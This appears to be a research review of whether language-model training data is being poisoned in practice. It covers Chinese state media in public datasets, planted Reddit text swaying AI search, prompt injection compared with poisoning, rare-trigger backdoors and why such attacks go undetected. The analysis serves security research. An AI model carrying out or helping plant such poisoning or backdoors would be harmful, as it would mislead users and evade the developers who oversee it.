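The strongest evidence that political control of text has changed deployed models comes from ordinary state media. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected, then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for documents that shared long passages with them. They found 3.1 million such documents, which was 1.64% of the total and about 41 times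 the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

Commercial models had probably trained on similar text. Given the first half of a distinctive 20-word phrase from state media, they completed it correctly 3–10% of the time. To test the effect, the researchers further trained the open model Llama 2 13B on state-scripted articles. After 6,400 of these, its answers in Chinese about China's government were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. News that the state controlled but hadn't scripted had a smaller effect.

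The experiment added the articles all together after ordinary pretraining, so it may overstate the effect they would have if scattered through a full training run. For commercial models, the evidence is indirect. The companion page by Waight and colleagues reports that in 75.3% of comparisons, human judges found answers to questions in Chinese more favourable to China than answers to the same questions in English. Across 37 countries, models were also more favourable to governments with tighter control of the media when asked in the local language. Other differences between languages could explain some of this, but the combined evidence makes it likely that training data has an effect.

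This case comes closer to meeting the two conditions than the Pravda network does, but it does not meet the one about intent. The Chinese government wrote the articles for human readers, and Waight and colleagues consider the influence on models so far "indirect and unintentional". That influence also depends on a very large amount of text. China's state media can supply millions of documents over many years, which few attackers could match.

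Poisoning a model may take much less effort in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) checked the public FineWeb datasets against a database of state-controlled outlets and found 118 million articles from those outlets. In several languages with little text online, state media made up a large share of the web data, up to 17.8% for Uyghur. A government that wanted to influence a model's answers in such a language would already be supplying a large part of the training data.

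### Why attackers might choose something cheaper

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that gets them what they want. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no case in which an attacker had used gradients, the calculations on which many published attacks depend. They then examined data from a company's phishing detector. In July 2022, about 9,000 phishing pages had left the detector uncertain. Most were simply unlike anything in its training data, and a sample of the others used tricks that phishers have known for decades. (*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, a 2024 study, describes these pages as having evaded the detector, which is a stronger claim.)

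A 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors gave a similar result. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so the query counts did not reflect the time people spent. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human work.

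Almost all of this evidence concerns evasion, not poisoning. It counts against poisoning attacks that require gradients, such as the image attacks of Geiping and colleagues, but many others don't. Spammers skew a filter by clicking a button, and a site owner can simply post false text. The economic argument still applies to these attacks, because an attacker can choose other ways of reaching the same goal. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that claim for network intrusion detectors, but cites their work instead of adding new evidence.

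In a 2023 talk on the domain-buying study he wrote with colleagues, Nicholas Carlini remarked that there had been about 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning but almost no "real" attacks. The number covers the whole field, of which poisoning is one part. Carlini blamed researchers for studying the possible impact of attacks more than whether anyone could carry them out, and went on to argue that poisoning web-scale datasets is practical.

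The table compares poisoning a language model's pretraining data with the main alternatives. The entries are rough, since each method covers many attacks.

| Method | Cost | Delay | Certainty | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning pretraining data | From cheap domains to hundreds of thousands of comments | Usually months, until a developer trains and releases a model | Low, because the attacker can't see the filters or later training | Potentially the life of the model, including downloaded copies |
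| Planting a page for retrieval | As little as one post or page | Hours to weeks | Easy to check by asking the chatbot | Until the page goes or the operator blocks it |
| Prompt injection | A short piece of text where the model will read it | Almost none once the model reads it | Varies by model, but the attacker can test it first | Usually one session |
| Ordinary intrusion | Varies with the victim's security | Almost none after entry | The attacker can see what they have reached | Until the victim discovers it |

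Most criminals have better options than poisoning training data. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports research in which 13 words of retrieved text on a site such as Reddit were often enough to make AI agents recommend spam or scams. A company that wants chatbots to praise its product can plant such text today and check the result. If it poisoned pretraining data instead, it would have to wait for a new model, and the effect might not last. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, fine-tuning on clean data removed most of a planted brand preference.

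Someone who wants a company's customer records would also have little reason to poison a model. Stolen passwords or a malicious software package can give direct access, and the thief knows within hours whether the attack worked. Hu and colleagues' rare-trigger backdoor seldom worked, even with half a million poisoned documents.

The comparison is less one-sided for smaller models and datasets. An attacker can test a poisoned fine-tuning dataset on an open model before uploading it, and can test a backdoored model directly before publishing it. The main uncertainty is whether anyone worth attacking will download the dataset or model.

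### Who might choose poisoning anyway

An attacker may accept the delay if the planted behaviour lasts. An operator can remove a false page from search results in an afternoon, but would probably have to retrain or replace a poisoned model, and couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. A state that wants access to many organisations over several years might value this persistence more than a thief would. It could also try many cheap attacks at once, since only a few need to succeed.

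Activists may not need a reliable attack, because publicity and extra work for AI companies could satisfy them even if no model changed. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who want to make future models less useful as a protest. The operators of Poison Fountain have already got some of their text into Common Crawl.

Propagandists' motives are harder to judge from their behaviour. Publishing millions of articles suggests that someone thinks it worthwhile, but copying other people's text takes little effort. Alyukov and colleagues point out that the people who run Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. A campaign can therefore continue for years without changing any model.

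If an attack succeeded, outsiders would struggle to trace it. Most AI companies don't publish their training data, and text spreads between sites before a crawler collects it. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state media came from a known government or news site. An investigator who found similar text in a poisoned model's training data would have trouble telling an attacker's copies from ordinary users' reposts.

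### What the lack of confirmed cases can show

How much to infer from the silence depends on how likely someone would have been to notice an attack. Suppose *p* is the probability, before looking at any evidence, that an attacker has poisoned a particular model, and *d* is the probability that people would have discovered the poisoning by now. If nobody has found any, the probability becomes

$$P(\text{poisoned} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p\,(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

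If *p* is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a 90% chance of discovery lowers the probability to about 1%, while a 5% chance lowers it only to 9.5%.

Developers test a model's accuracy before release, and millions of users would notice if an attack made a popular chatbot write gibberish or regularly give a false answer to a common question. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has poisoned a major model's training data in a way that damages it for everyone. It is weaker evidence against attacks that add a slight political or commercial bias, which people may notice but can't easily attribute to deliberate poisoning.

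A backdoor with a rare trigger is closer to the second, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears, and an attacker who wants to keep the backdoor would use it sparingly. Even a victim who saw a coding agent run a malicious command might blame prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Years without a confirmed case would therefore be weak evidence that no such backdoors exist, since there could be a few that nobody has used.

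Searches for poisoned data are better evidence than the absence of news reports, but they have covered only a small part of the data used for training. Carlini and colleagues found no malicious replacements in the image datasets they checked, but those datasets were public, and the search took place in 2022, before most of the work on poisoning language models. Only the developers can search private training data, and a company that found poison there might fix the problem without telling anyone.
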